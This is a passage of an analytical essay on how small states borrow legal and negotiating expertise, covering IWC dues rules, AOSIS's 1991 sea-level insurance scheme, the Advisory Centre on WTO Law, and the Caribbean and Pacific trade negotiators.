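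In 2011 Britain pressed the commission to act against suspected vote buying. Members had been able to pay their dues in cash or by cheque, which made it easy for someone else to pay. The commission then required a bank transfer from an account belonging to the government or a state institution. The rule makes the final payment visible, but a donor can still put money into a treasury shortly before the treasury pays. It also doesn't cover flights, hotels or daily allowances.

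Since then members have argued more about how to keep poor states voting. At the 2024 meeting in Lima, Antigua and Barbuda argued for separating the right to vote from the payment of dues, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2024). That would leave outsiders little reason to pay a state's dues, but it would also weaken every member's reason to pay its own. The commission instead made smaller changes that encouraged governments to pay and to use payment plans, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024). Members could not agree on new rules on how many members must be present for a vote. They also condemned reported influence and intimidation against Benin.

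### Antigua and Barbuda's resolution in 2026

Japan left the commission in 2019, but Antigua and Barbuda kept proposing steps towards commercial whaling, in 2022, 2024 and 2026. eNCA's *Plan to overturn commercial whaling moratorium sinks in Peru* quotes a campaigner who took the 2024 proposal, which was withdrawn, as proof that Japan still had influence. That may be right, since a donor can keep giving aid after it leaves a commission, but a government that believed in its position would also be expected to persist.

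The 2026 draft asked for a task force on reviving the commission's method for calculating commercial quotas. Palau, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia and Togo co-sponsored it. Antigua and Barbuda has never hunted whales commercially and has no whaling fleet.

This time the challenge also came from within the country. Eleven local environmental groups asked Prime Minister Gaston Browne to withdraw the text. In *Whose Whales?* (2026), Gilkes, a local conservationist, writes that the issue is whom Antigua represents when it votes. A local polling firm had telephoned 508 residents in May and June and found that 64% opposed commercial whaling and 68% did not know that their government supported it at the commission, with a margin of error of about four points. An ocean conservation trust commissioned the poll, and the government dismissed it, as OceanCare's *Antigua and Barbuda's government dismisses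 its own citizens' views on whaling* (2026) reports. The 68% figure matters more for judging capture, because voters cannot correct a position they have never heard of. But voters may be just as unaware of many small states' positions at specialist treaty meetings, including positions that conservationists like.

The commission met in Hobart, Australia, from late September to 2 October. On the last day Grenada, which had not co-sponsored the resolution, withdrew it, according to Mongabay's *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026). OceanCare's *IWC70* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to heavy opposition and says that Antigua and Barbuda then tried and failed to block an increase in the commission's budget.

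The conservation side also lost. A proposal for a South Atlantic sanctuary, which Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay first made in the late 1990s, fell one vote short of the required three-quarters majority in 2024, according to Kämmerer's *Blog zur IWC-Tagung 2026* (2026). In Hobart it fell four votes short. Finland and Luxembourg, which support the sanctuary, did not attend, according to taz's *„Bittere Bilanz“ für Meeressäuger* (2026), but their two votes would not have been enough.

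## Volunteer lawyers for the small islands in the first climate talks, 1990–1997

Twelve years after Seychelles put outsiders into its delegation to win a vote at the whaling commission, governments began negotiating the first UN climate treaty. Small islands in several oceans borrowed lawyers through a coalition, and a London charity supplied the lawyers for free. The lawyers' best-known work was a plan for rich countries to pay for land and homes lost to the rising sea. It dropped out of the draft treaty within six months, but the islands kept asking for something similar, and in 2022 the treaty's members agreed to set up a fund.

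### An alliance and a law charity

The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) formed in 1990, the year of the Second World Climate Conference in Geneva. Ministers at that conference named small island and low-lying coastal developing countries among the countries whose survival climate change threatened most. Talks on a climate convention opened in February 1991 and had to finish before the Rio summit of June 1992.

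The islands already had some knowledge of the science. Toussaint (2023), in *Loss and Damage, Climate Victims, and International Climate Law*, notes that they had early access to climate research in the late 1980s and gained a role in the work of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel. Toussaint drew on the conference archive and interviews with six people who took part in the talks.

Legal drafting was harder to come by. The Centre for International Environmental Law (CIEL) had a London office, soon renamed the Foundation for International Environmental Law and Development (FIELD). The lawyers on its AOSIS work included Durwood Zaelke, Philippe Sands, James Cameron and Jake Werksman. In *Advocate James Cameron on Chernobyl, COP 26* (Thomas 2021), Cameron said that the Chernobyl reactor accident had drawn him to environmental law. The Soviet Union had not warned its neighbours about the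 fallout, and no government sued another over it. Sands published a book on the law of the accident in 1988. Both men had therefore thought about how states should pay for harm that crosses borders, and the islands' later proposals reflect this.

The charity, the Centre for International Environmental Law, wrote a briefing document for the islands' delegates, *The Alliance of Small Island States* (1991). The Pacific islands' environment organisation holds versions 2.1 and 4.1 in its library, so the lawyers apparently kept revising it. The lawyers also wrote background papers, drafted texts and represented the alliance in the negotiations. One of them told Toussaint that larger powers bully smaller ones by outnumbering them and by sending people who sound authoritative about the law. The charity's lawyers "weren't intimidated by other lawyers". Climate law was new, so older lawyers had no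 head start in it.

The free legal advice given to small island developing countries during the climate talks still needed funding. JM Fund's *Foundation for International Environmental Law and Development* (1991) records a foundation grant for this advice, dated 4 September 1991. The grant specified the subject of the advice but left the islands to decide their own positions.

### Vanuatu's American ambassador

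Robert Van Lierop, the first chair of AOSIS, was a foreigner too, an American civil rights lawyer who had worked for the NAACP and made films about Mozambique's struggle for independence. Around 1981 Vanuatu's prime minister, Walter Lini, and a young diplomat, Nikenike Vurobaravu, recruited him to represent their newly independent country at the UN. He told Gabbatiss (2023), in *The Carbon Brief Interview*, that he became chair because it was Vanuatu's turn to lead the group when the climate talks began.

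Van Lierop served Vanuatu for over a decade and spoke for it as its ambassador, unlike a temporary outside adviser. He lost his place in the talks in 1994, at what he calls "a very inopportune moment".

His best-known argument in the talks was that islands could not wait for conclusive proof of global warming, because "the proof, we fear, will kill us". AOSIS's *The 1991 Proposal on Elements for a Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1991), the outline treaty that Vanuatu submitted for the alliance in June 1991, contained the same idea as a precautionary principle, which would have created a legal duty to act against serious threats before there was conclusive scientific proof. It also included the polluter-pays principle, a clause preserving existing rules on states' liability for damage, and a right for small islands to take part in the committees that would run the treaty.

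The small islands got only some of what they asked for. Article 3.3 of the 1992 convention contains the precautionary principle, but only as something states "should" follow, with a qualification about cost-effectiveness. The islands also got a reserved seat on the bureau that organises the annual conferences of the parties. The convention left out the polluter-pays principle and the liability clause. When they signed, several small island states restated the liability point in their own declarations, which did not need other states' consent.

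### The insurance pool, clause by clause

Michael Wilford, a maritime and insurance lawyer who worked as a consultant for FIELD, wrote a background paper for AOSIS in June 1991 on insuring against sea level rise. In December, Vanuatu submitted AOSIS's full scheme, *An Insurance mechanism for the consequences of sea level rise* (1991), with explanatory notes.

The scheme proposed a climate fund to pay for measures such as sea walls, and a separate insurance pool to compensate the most exposed island and low-lying coastal developing countries for loss and damage caused by sea level rise. Industrialised countries would have to finance the pool. The islands would pay no premiums, so the pool resembled insurance mainly in its rules for claims. Paying and claimant countries would jointly control the authority that ran the pool.

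No contributions would be due until ten years after the convention took effect, and then only if the average global sea level had been rising at an agreed rate. If it had not, the authority would check again every five years. The notes suggested that scientists could use the ten years to establish how much temperatures and sea level would rise. According to the notes, claims might still be decades away, so the money could grow. At 5% interest above inflation, a $1 billion fund would reach $4.3 billion in 30 years and about $7 billion in 40.

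An island could claim payment only after both the rate and the total height of global sea-level rise had passed agreed figures and a further year had gone by. The sea along the stretch of coast in question also had to reach an agreed height above a base level recorded in advance. The global test tied payment to climate change. The local test was necessary because land can also sink or rise, so the same global rise floods some coasts sooner than others.

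Each government would list its assets at risk and agree their value with the authority within ten years, long before most losses. This would avoid arguments over a village's value after the sea had taken it. The gross domestic product of the insured area would set the value of anything with a market price. Because that measure gives far too low a value for an atoll where little money changes hands, the notes proposed counting "total economic value", which includes the value of keeping a place available for future use and the value people place on its existence. They also mentioned that if an island drowned, its people might lose their economic rights over the surrounding 200 miles of sea.

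The pool would cover the loss of abandoned land and much of the cost of living with floods, such as raising houses on piles when a threat was immediate. The climate fund would pay for work done well in advance, such as building a sea wall. The pool would not cover commercially insured property. The authority could consider whether a country might have prevented a loss, but it had to take into account whether the country had had the money to do so. If valid claims exceeded the pool, claimants would share the money "on an equitable basis".

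The hardest numbers were still blank: the percentage of national income that rich countries would contribute, the rate of sea level rise, and the number of centimetres at which an area became insurable. Leaving them blank let delegations discuss how the pool would work without first agreeing on what it would cost. Without those numbers, nobody can calculate whether the pool would have started paying out by now.

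### A formula borrowed from nuclear law

The scheme's formula came from the 1963 Brussels Supplementary Convention on nuclear accidents. Under that treaty and the one it supplements, the reactor's operator pays first, whether or not it was at fault. The state where the reactor stands pays next, and if the damage exceeds those two payments, all the member states contribute. Half of each member's contribution depends on its gross national product and half on the thermal power of its reactors, a rough measure of the risk the member creates.

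Wilford and his colleagues kept only the last, collective layer and replaced reactor power with carbon dioxide emissions. Nobody would have to prove that a particular country had caused a particular flood. As Toussaint points out, this suited a negotiation in which the United States and other industrialised countries rejected any talk of liability. It also spread responsibility so widely that no payer had to admit to any.

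A country's share of the bill is the average of its share of the payers' total GNP and its share of their total emissions, both in the year before the contribution. Suppose three hypothetical countries agree to contribute 0.1% of their combined GNP of $10 trillion. The pool receives $10 billion, divided as follows.

| Country | GNP | CO₂ emissions | Share of the bill | Payment | Payment as % of own GNP |
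|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 trillion | 5 billion tonnes | 61.25% | $6.125 billion | 0.10% |
| B | $3 trillion | 1 billion tonnes | 21.25% | $2.125 billion | 0.07% |
| C | $1 trillion | 2 billion tonnes | 17.5% | $1.75 billion | 0.175% |

Country C has 10% of the GNP and 25% of the emissions, which average to 17.5%. It pays a share of its income about two and a half times as large as B's, though B is richer and cleaner.

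According to the notes attached to the proposal, the formula would encourage industrialised countries to limit their emissions, but that encouragement looks weak. If C halved its emissions, its payment would fall to about $1.21 billion, a saving of roughly 54 cents for each tonne avoided. A and B would have to make up the difference, because the size of the pool depends only on GNP. If all three halved their emissions, none of their contributions would fall. A better reason to cut emissions was that a slower rise in sea level would postpone both the contribution and the claims.

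Only one year's emissions counted, so a country that had burned coal since the eighteenth century owed nothing extra for it. Leaving out past emissions was odd for islands that had told the same talks that responsibility for the problem lay "historically" with industrialised countries. Toussaint thinks the most likely explanation is that Wilford followed the international fund for oil spills, which charged its members according to the oil they had received in the previous year. A charge based on past emissions would probably have met even stiffer resistance.

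### Out of the treaty in 1992, and back as a fund

The proposal moved quickly at first. It became a conference paper on 17 December 1991, and two days later it appeared in square brackets as Annex V of the draft treaty, in the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee's *Consolidated working document* (1991). The alliance's wording was almost unchanged. The committee's staff renumbered the clauses but left the old cross-references, so one clause refers to a paragraph 4 that the annex does not have.

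The insurance scheme stayed in an annex to the draft convention until the last session, in New York in May 1992. *The insurance scheme proposed by AOSIS*, Wilford's chapter in a 1993 United Nations University book, explains that negotiators then removed all the substantive annexes. They had run out of time to settle the details before Rio, and some countries thought the convention should not contain detailed mechanisms.

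Toussaint gives more weight to politics. Developing countries wanted the United States, then the largest emitter, to join the treaty. Early in 1992 the Group of 77, led by India, China and Brazil, agreed at a meeting in Kuala Lumpur to soften its language on guilt and historical responsibility. Negotiators later dropped a paragraph that would have made the countries responsible for climate damage pay compensation. The two explanations are compatible, since negotiators can cite a shortage of time when they delete something that powerful countries dislike. Legal advice could not have stopped the islands' largest allies from giving way.

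Some traces of Wilford's scheme remain in the convention. Article 4.8 requires members to "give full consideration" to the actions, including insurance, that vulnerable developing countries need, and it lists small islands first. Article 4.4 obliges developed countries to help vulnerable ones with the costs of adapting. Wilford wrote that his scheme was aimed at these costs, but this overstates how much of it survived, because his own notes had left protective works to the other fund. The duty to consider insurance also does not oblige anyone to pay for it. AOSIS (1999) complained that Article 4.8 and its counterpart for the poorest countries had not received the attention they needed.

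AOSIS made another proposal with an insurance component in 2008. In 2021 a group of 134 developing countries asked for a loss and damage facility, and the conference rejected it. The next year, at COP27 in Sharm el-Sheikh, governments agreed to create a fund. It only partly resembles the 1991 plan. Contributions are voluntary and follow no formula, and the fund is for vulnerable developing countries generally, for harm from storms and drought as well as from the sea. When the conference president introduced the agenda item, he announced that it did not involve liability or compensation, a position rich countries had written into the 2015 decision adopting the Paris Agreement.

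*Why we stay in the room*, by Fiji's chief negotiator (Michael, 2026), traces the fund directly to Vanuatu's 1991 proposal. It reports that the fund's first call for proposals drew requests for $2.8 billion against a budget of $342 million, or about 12 cents for each dollar requested.

### The draft protocol of 1994

The convention set no binding targets for cutting emissions, and the islands sought those next. In September 1994 Trinidad and Tobago submitted a complete draft protocol for the alliance that would have required developed countries to cut carbon dioxide emissions to 20% below their 1990 levels by 2005. The timing showed some procedural skill, because the convention requires the secretariat to circulate a proposed protocol at least six months before the meeting that is to adopt it, and the first COP was due to open in Berlin in late March 1995.

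The Berlin meeting agreed to negotiate stronger commitments for developed countries rather than adopt the islands' draft. Those talks produced the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997, which committed developed countries as a group to cut emissions of six greenhouse gases by at least 5% below 1990 levels, on average over 2008–2012. The islands had asked for a much larger cut of 20%, and sooner. A conference in Toronto had already recommended a similar cut in 1988. The islands' contribution was to submit a finished legal text by the deadline, which made it harder for other governments to argue that there was nothing ready to negotiate.

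FIELD's lawyers also worked on other countries' ideas. Brazil had proposed fining developed countries that missed their emissions targets and giving the money to developing countries. According to *On being companions and strangers* (Riley-Case, 2019), a FIELD partner helped turn this proposal into the Clean Development Mechanism, under which rich countries could earn credits by paying for emission cuts in poorer ones. Rich countries found this market much easier to accept than a penalty. Vulnerable countries still got something from it, because a levy on the credits later provided money for the Adaptation Fund.

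A speaker at a 1999 AOSIS workshop said that "there was not much to celebrate" in the state of the negotiations (IISD, *Summary report, 14–16 July 1999*, 1999).

### How much influence, and whose idea

*Borrowing power to influence international negotiations* (Betzold, 2010) gives the most favourable assessment of the alliance's early years. Betzold, who later published the research on delegation size as Klöck, starts from the view that power largely determines how negotiations run and end, but that a weak party can still have influence if it draws on outside sources of power. Betzold concludes that AOSIS did this between 1990 and 1997, and that it shaped the talks far more than its own power would have predicted.

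The islands did better than their own power would predict, but that power was so small that almost any success would have exceeded the prediction. The finding also covers all outside sources of help together, so public sympathy and the IPCC's projections may have helped the islands as much as the lawyers did. *The role of the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS)* (Ashe, Van Lierop and Cherian, 1999) goes further and calls the 1992 convention a "singular triumph" for the islands, but Van Lierop was judging his own work.

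The wording that survived suggests that the lawyers had a more modest influence. The islands kept a principle, a place on a list and a seat on the bureau, but lost the levy, the liability clause and the 20% cut, which would have cost rich countries money. Cameron himself says that success or failure at these conferences usually depends on the United States and China. The lawyers seem to have helped most with the agenda and the vocabulary, where good drafting could make up for the islands' small economies.

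Who came up with the insurance pool is less clear. Toussaint largely credits Wilford with the drafting. An interviewee called Wilford the "brains behind the proposal" but also described a wider team of lawyers and AOSIS delegates under Van Lierop's leadership. David Pearce, an economist at University College London, helped with the formula, using data from the reinsurance companies Swiss Re and Munich Re. Van Lierop recalls no single moment of invention, but says parts of the idea came from his civil rights work, in which he looked for goals that would change the balance of power between the two sides.

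Wilford's paper of June 1991 came six months before the alliance's submission, so the lawyers probably designed the insurance pool. That June, though, Vanuatu also proposed a climate fund to compensate developing countries for damage they could not insure. The islands may well have come up with the demand for compensation themselves, and the lawyers may have added the insurance pool to make it presentable. Who contributed what is unlikely to become much clearer, because Wilford declined Toussaint's request for an interview on account of his age, and the interviews took place almost thirty years after the events.

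The lawyers' influence shows most clearly in what the scheme left out. Its notes listed hurricanes among the expected effects of climate change, but the scheme did not cover them, because nobody could yet prove that warming had caused a particular storm. Sea level was easier to measure, and one participant told Toussaint that it also gave "quite a good visual image of vulnerability". A Caribbean finance minister might have chosen to cover hurricanes. In August 1992, three months after negotiators dropped the annex, Hurricane Andrew struck the Bahamas. The pool would not have paid for that damage, and it might not have paid anyone for decades.

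Still, this does not look much like capture. The alliance's diplomats kept a coalition together across several oceans, decided what to submit, and spoke for it in the negotiations, which outsiders could not have done for them. They also kept demanding money for loss and damage long after the lawyers of 1991 had moved on to other work, which governments would have been unlikely to do for somebody else's idea. Vurobaravu, the young diplomat who had helped to recruit Van Lierop, was president of Vanuatu by the time Van Lierop gave his interview in 2023.

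## Legal aid and regional negotiators in trade talks, 1995–2026

The climate convention required rich countries to consider the islands' needs but gave the islands no practical way to enforce this. By contrast, when the World Trade Organization (WTO) opened in January 1995, every member gained the right to challenge another member's trade rules before a panel of experts, though few poor members could afford to use it.

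### Rights that cost money to use

A government that thinks another has broken WTO rules first asks for talks. If the talks don't settle the dispute within 60 days, the government can ask for a panel to rule on it, and either side can appeal the panel's report. The ruling stands unless every member, including the winner, rejects it. If the loser neither complies nor agrees on compensation, the winner can impose trade sanctions.

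Developing countries brought 9 of the 22 disputes that began in 1995 but only 7 of the 44 that began in 1998, according to Plaisier and Wijmenga's 2004 study for the Dutch government, *Evaluation of Trade-Related Technical Assistance*. No African government had brought a dispute by the end of 2003.

In May 2026 Fiji's trade officials told a parliamentary committee that the country had never brought or faced a dispute in nearly 30 years of WTO membership. The government has no trade lawyers. Its mission in Geneva, where the WTO is based, also covers human rights, labour, health and telecommunications, and some other members have no mission there. The officials said that private trade lawyers charge 300 to 700 Swiss francs (CHF) an hour and that one dispute can cost CHF 1 million to 2.5 million, according to the Parliament of Fiji's *Review Report on the Agreement Establishing the Advisory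 Centre on WTO Law* (2026).

A small country can also win a case and gain little. Antigua and Barbuda, with about 100,000 people, won a ruling that American restrictions on online gambling broke US commitments, but sanctions by such a small market could hardly hurt the United States.

### A law centre with an endowment

In 1998 two Geneva delegates, one Dutch and one Colombian, began informal meetings on how to give poorer WTO members a fairer chance in disputes. The WTO secretariat has to stay neutral and could not act as anyone's lawyer, so the group designed a separate intergovernmental organisation, the Advisory Centre on WTO Law. Twenty-nine governments signed its founding agreement in Seattle in 1999, and it opened in July 2001.

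The Advisory Centre on WTO Law (ACWL) works like a legal aid office for governments. It gives members free advice on WTO law, trains their officials, and represents them in disputes for a fee. Rich members supply most of the money but cannot use its lawyers. Poorer members make one payment into an endowment fund, and the least developed countries (LDCs) can use the Centre without joining. The table combines the contributions in the 1999 agreement with the rates in ACWL's *Fees*.

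| Category | Share of world trade or income level | Original payment to join | Fee per hour | Maximum for one dispute, with appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | At least 1.5%, or high income | $300,000 | CHF 324 | CHF 276,696 |
| B | 0.15–1.5%, or upper middle income | $100,000 | CHF 243 | CHF 207,522 |
| C | Below 0.15% | $50,000 | CHF 162 | CHF 138,348 |
| LDCs | UN list | None | CHF 40 | CHF 34,160 |

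The maximum charges all correspond to 854 hours of work. The Fijian officials' figures for a private firm work out to between 3,300 and 3,600 hours. Either their estimate was high, or much of the saving comes from the Centre's cap on billable hours as well as its lower rate.

By 2026 the Advisory Centre on WTO Law (ACWL) had 46 developing and 12 developed members, and 43 least developed countries could use its services without joining, according to ACWL's *Members*. Seven small or poor economies, including Barbados, Belize and Samoa, joined between December 2025 and March 2026.

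### When two clients are on opposite sides

The Advisory Centre on WTO Law cannot represent both sides of a case, and developing countries often bring cases against each other. Article 8 of its founding agreement, which Australia's foreign ministry published as *The Agreement Establishing the Advisory Centre on WTO Law* (1999), sets an order of priority: least developed countries, then members that accepted the original agreement, then those that joined later. Between clients of equal rank, the Centre represents whichever asks first, usually the complainant, and helps the other pay for a private firm.

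In 2002, India challenged the extra tariff cuts that the European Communities, as the EU was then known at the WTO, gave to countries fighting the drug trade. Colombia, Ecuador, Peru and Venezuela, which benefited from the cuts, joined the case to defend them. The Advisory Centre on WTO Law represented India and helped fund a private firm for the four Andean countries. The Centre had also helped Paraguay, whose interests matched India's. Some delegates objected because a country that couldn't use the Centre's lawyers, since they were already representing its opponent, might then face several governments using them.

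The donors faced a different conflict, because seven of the Centre's first nine rich members belonged to the EU and the EC was its clients' most frequent target. Plaisier and Wijmenga report that several other rich governments refused to contribute because they felt they would "fund their opponents".

The founders tried to keep donors from influencing the cases. Donors paid into the endowment or committed to several years of support, so they could not easily cut off the money when a client sued them. A member that leaves gets no refund. According to ACWL's *Organisational Structure*, people on the management board serve in a personal capacity and agree not to take instructions from any government.

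The Centre still depends partly on its donors despite its endowment. Its founders expected investment income and fees to cover its costs after five years, but both fell short early on. Fijian officials said Britain and Germany had recently contributed around $1 million to keep the fund going.

### Smaller cases, pursued further

The best early evidence of the Centre's effect comes from Bown and McCulloch (2009), in *Developing Countries, Dispute Settlement, and the Advisory Centre on WTO Law*. They examined all 388 disputes begun from 1995 to 2008, comparing how countries behaved before and after they first used the Centre, and comparing its cases with similar ones in which developing countries used other lawyers.

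The number of disputes that developing countries began each year fell after 2001, from 13 to about 11, counting each pair of opponents separately. But the number begun by the United States and the EC together fell from 20 a year to fewer than six, so developing countries' share of the total grew. The Centre acted for the complainant in 19 disputes, as many as the United States brought over the same period.

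Of 17 governments that used the Centre's lawyers in disputes, 16 had taken part in a dispute before. The exception was Chad, which joined Brazil's case against American cotton subsidies as a third party. Bown and McCulloch did not find this surprising, because the Centre is not allowed to look for clients or approach exporters, so a government has to notice by itself that another country may be breaking the rules.

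Experienced countries did use the system differently. Thirteen of them sued alone with the Centre's help, eight for the first time. Most had previously joined cases led by larger countries, or shared the work with others whose exports had suffered from the same measure. Seven took their own case to a panel ruling for the first time. Earlier, a country short of money might have dropped a strong case or accepted a weak settlement.

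They also sued over smaller amounts of trade. Bown and McCulloch compared 11 disputes over anti-dumping duties, which governments impose on imports they consider unfairly cheap. In the five cases with the Centre's help, exporters had lost an average of $1.9 million a year in sales. In the six without it, the average loss was $20 million. The smallest case was Bangladesh's complaint about an Indian duty on batteries, which had wiped out exports of about $315,000 a year. A private law firm could easily have charged more than several years of those sales, but Bangladesh used the Centre and reached a settlement.

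Eleven cases are too few to prove much. Countries choose their lawyers, and exporters with large sales at stake may already have had firms they trusted. Governments might also have learned how to sue alone by first taking part in joint cases, as Bown and McCulloch acknowledge. The evidence fits the idea that cheaper lawyers made smaller claims worth bringing, but it doesn't rule out these explanations.

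The study also found that developing countries mostly sued over measures that were easy to see, such as anti-dumping duties, which the importing government must announce to the exporters affected, and seldom over hidden subsidies to competitors. Legal aid does not help countries find hidden violations. Cheap lawyers could even make the problem worse, because private firms have less reason to search for violations if the client will take the case to the Centre.

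The Fijian officials gave the Centre more credit than this record supports. They cited Antigua's gambling case and a Brazilian victory over Canadian aircraft subsidies as examples of its work, but neither country is on Bown and McCulloch's list of clients.

### The Dutch evaluation

Plaisier and Wijmenga assessed the Centre's first two and a half years for the Dutch foreign ministry's evaluation department. They rated its effectiveness good, its efficiency at least fair and its relevance fair. By December 2003 it had worked on 14 disputes for seven countries. Its clients had won three, lost two and settled three, and six were ongoing.

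Those ratings rest largely on interviews with delegates from 12 countries, nearly all of them users. The advice was confidential, so the consultants could not check whether it was right. The Netherlands had also helped found the Centre and committed $2.25 million to it, and a Dutch official chaired its general assembly.

Some of the interview evidence is still useful. Private firms earn more from longer cases, whereas the Centre sometimes told clients to drop weak arguments or not to sue at all. Most followed its advice. A few governments kept arguments the Centre wanted to cut because they had political reasons for making them, so they were still setting their own policy.

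The same evaluation covered two other bodies in Geneva. The Agency for International Trade, Information and Cooperation (AITIC) supported "less advantaged" members with publications, translations, workshops and one-to-one help. It had services for countries without a Geneva mission, whereas the Centre could help those countries only once they had a legal question.

The Quaker United Nations Office ran a programme on the WTO's agreement on patents and other intellectual property. It hosted meetings at Quaker House and residential seminars for negotiators, much as Quaker campaigners had done during the law of the sea talks. An evaluation compared this work with the 2001 Doha Declaration, in which members agreed that the patent rules should not stop governments from protecting public health, and with a 2003 decision that made it easier for poor countries to import generic medicines. African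 governments, Brazil, India and several medical charities were pressing for the same results, so the seminars' contribution is hard to isolate. They may have mattered most because delegates could ask basic questions there without committing their governments.

### From suing to drafting

Dispute settlement applies existing rules, but a poor country may care more about changing them. In its first years the Centre gave little help with negotiations. Plaisier and Wijmenga found that members mostly wanted advice on possible disputes or on whether their draft laws complied with WTO rules. They rated the Centre's contribution to negotiating capacity as only fair.

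In 2001, WTO members agreed to negotiate limits on fisheries subsidies. Governments spend billions on fuel and boats for fishing fleets, which can then take more fish than the sea replaces. *Assisting Developing and Least Developed Countries in Legal Aspects of WTO Negotiations* explains that the Centre's lawyers had to learn fisheries law and the law of the sea for these talks. They turn a government's ideas into treaty language and work out what other members' proposals would oblige it to do, but leave political positions to the government.

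The Centre also has a practical reason for that restraint. When two clients are on opposite sides of a dispute, it can send the second to another firm, but in a negotiation all its clients take part in the same talks. India, one of its members, wanted a 25-year exemption for developing countries from some of the limits. A small coastal state whose waters attract large foreign fleets could have good reason to object. The Centre can explain to both what a clause means, but it would soon lose one of them as a client if it told them which positions to take.

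Because the Centre's advice is confidential, clauses from its drafts cannot be traced into the final text the way the small islands' insurance scheme can. There is a clearer example of its legal analysis helping several countries. During talks on a separate agreement on climate and trade, Costa Rica asked the Centre whether the planned deal was compatible with WTO rules. Fiji, which took part in the talks but did not belong to the Centre, told its parliament about the detailed answer.

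The first fisheries agreement, adopted in 2022, bans subsidies for illegal fishing, for fishing overfished stocks, and for fishing in parts of the high seas that no regional body manages. It took effect on 15 September 2025, and 119 members had accepted it by April 2026, according to WTO (2026). Negotiators left out broader limits on subsidies that encourage overfishing, then tried and failed to agree on them in Abu Dhabi in 2024, as Dialogue Earth reports. In May 2026 a deputy head of the WTO was still urging members to advance the talks, according to Freight News' *WTO calls for urgent action on fisheries subsidies* (2026). The first agreement will lapse in September 2029, four years after it took effect, unless members adopt the broader limits by then or decide to keep it.

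Naidu (2025), in *Reeling Towards Termination*, a paper for the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, argues that a restricted and politically pressured process weakened confidence in the first agreement, and that in some cases "no deal may be fairer than an imbalanced one". A lawyer's advice on what a text would do is less useful to a delegation that was absent from the meeting where a few large members settled the text.

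The Centre's work is now mostly advice. In 2025 it gave 201 legal opinions to 36 countries, eight of them least developed countries, and took on one new dispute (ACWL, 2026). The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which stopped working in December 2019. A government that loses before a panel can therefore often avoid a final ruling by appealing, which has made suing less attractive.

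### One negotiator for the Caribbean

In 1997, Caribbean governments set up the Caribbean Regional Negotiating Machinery, a joint team of trade specialists, to advise them and negotiate for them. Shridath Ramphal, a Guyanese former secretary-general of the Commonwealth, led the team. Unlike an outside adviser, it answered to governments in the region. Aid donors helped pay for it, including Britain, then an EU member.

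The Machinery's largest negotiation was with the EU. Former European colonies had long sold bananas, sugar and other goods to Europe on better terms than their competitors. The WTO had allowed this exception only until the end of 2007, after which Caribbean exporters could face higher tariffs. The Machinery's director-general, the Jamaican economist and diplomat Richard Bernal, led the Caribbean side. Negotiators finished the text in December 2007, and most governments signed it in October 2008.

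The agreement gave Caribbean goods free access to the EU, apart from short transitions for sugar and rice. In return, the Caribbean would phase out tariffs on about 87% of its imports from the EU over 25 years. The agreement also covered services, investment, competition, government purchasing and intellectual property. One clause required Caribbean governments to give the EU any better terms they later gave to another major trading economy.

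Norman Girvan, a Jamaican economist who had headed the Association of Caribbean States, became the Caribbean deal's best-known critic. He argued that the negotiators had presented political choices as technical matters, which he called "technification", and that this left ministers, parliaments and the public poorly placed to question them. A deal needed to cover only goods to meet the WTO deadline, and several African and Pacific governments signed goods-only deals at about that time. The Caribbean had accepted much more, including subjects that developing countries had resisted at the WTO.

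Bernal and other defenders replied that the Machinery had followed mandates from ministers, who received regular reports and approved the result. They also argued that the wider scope was in the region's interest. Most Caribbean economies earn more from services such as tourism than from goods, and the agreement opened parts of the European market to their entertainers and other professionals. Bruce Golding, Jamaica's prime minister, also defended the agreement publicly.

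Both accounts could be true, since ministers can approve a mandate without understanding what their negotiators trade away under it. Between the end of the talks and the signing, Guyana's president, Bharrat Jagdeo, held a national consultation. He then refused to sign with the others. Guyana signed a few days later, after the parties had added a declaration promising a review every five years. One government could therefore still question the text, but only when it had little choice beyond accepting or rejecting it.

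The specialists were the region's own, so this differs from capture by an outside provider of expertise. The problem was that the governments had pooled their negotiating expertise but kept too few people at home to check the result. In 2009 they moved the Machinery into the Caribbean Community's secretariat, which put it under closer political control.

### The Pacific office that its opponents funded

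The Pacific islands faced a different problem, because Australia and New Zealand funded the islands' negotiators while negotiating against them. The two countries wanted a trade agreement, known as PACER Plus, with the 14 island members of the Pacific Islands Forum. The Forum's secretariat was an obvious source of advice for the islands, but Australia and New Zealand are also Forum members.

The islands' Office of the Chief Trade Adviser opened in Vanuatu in March 2010. Australia and New Zealand had promised in October 2009 to fund it as part of the agreement to start the talks. Australia's share was A$500,000 a year and New Zealand's NZ$650,000, according to Scoop's *Pacific* (2011). The total was roughly US$1 million a year at 2011 exchange rates, or about US$70,000 for each island state.

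*Unity and Discord in the Pacific*, a Griffith University study, describes Australia's help to Pacific island negotiators as highly unusual, because negotiators seldom help the other side to negotiate better. Solomon Times quotes Richard Marles, then responsible for Pacific island affairs in the Australian government, as saying that Australia's main aim was the islands' economic development. An agreement that the islands understood would also be more likely to last.

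The dispute over the independence of the Office of the Chief Trade Adviser began with its first adviser, Chris Noonan, a law professor from Auckland. Scoop's *Chief Trade Adviser on board* records that he was appointed through the Pacific Islands Forum secretariat. By 2011 the office described itself as "now an independent entity", controlled by the islands through a board of seven ministers and senior officials, according to Scoop's *Office of the Chief Trade Adviser for Forum Island Countries*. Campaign groups in the region still doubted that it could be independent while it depended on Australian and New Zealand grants.

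Having a board settled who instructed the adviser, but not how much work the office had money to do. In August 2010, five months after the office opened, Noonan was asking the EU and the Commonwealth Secretariat for funding. Without it, the office would be "very constrained" in what it could do, according to RNZ's *Pacific islands chief trade advisor seeks extra funding* (2010). New Zealand did not sign a two-year grant until July 2011. An opponent that funds the other side's advice year by year can limit that advice without giving orders, by leaving the other side unable to commission a study. Because the office existed to serve these particular talks, it also had little reason to advise the islands to abandon them.

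The result was poor for the islands, whatever the cause. Their priorities included development aid and labour mobility, meaning access to temporary jobs in Australia and New Zealand, but labour mobility ended up in a separate arrangement that is not legally binding. Fiji and Papua New Guinea, the two largest island economies, did not join the agreement, PACER Plus, which took effect in December 2020. Eight of the 14 island states are now parties, according to its website.

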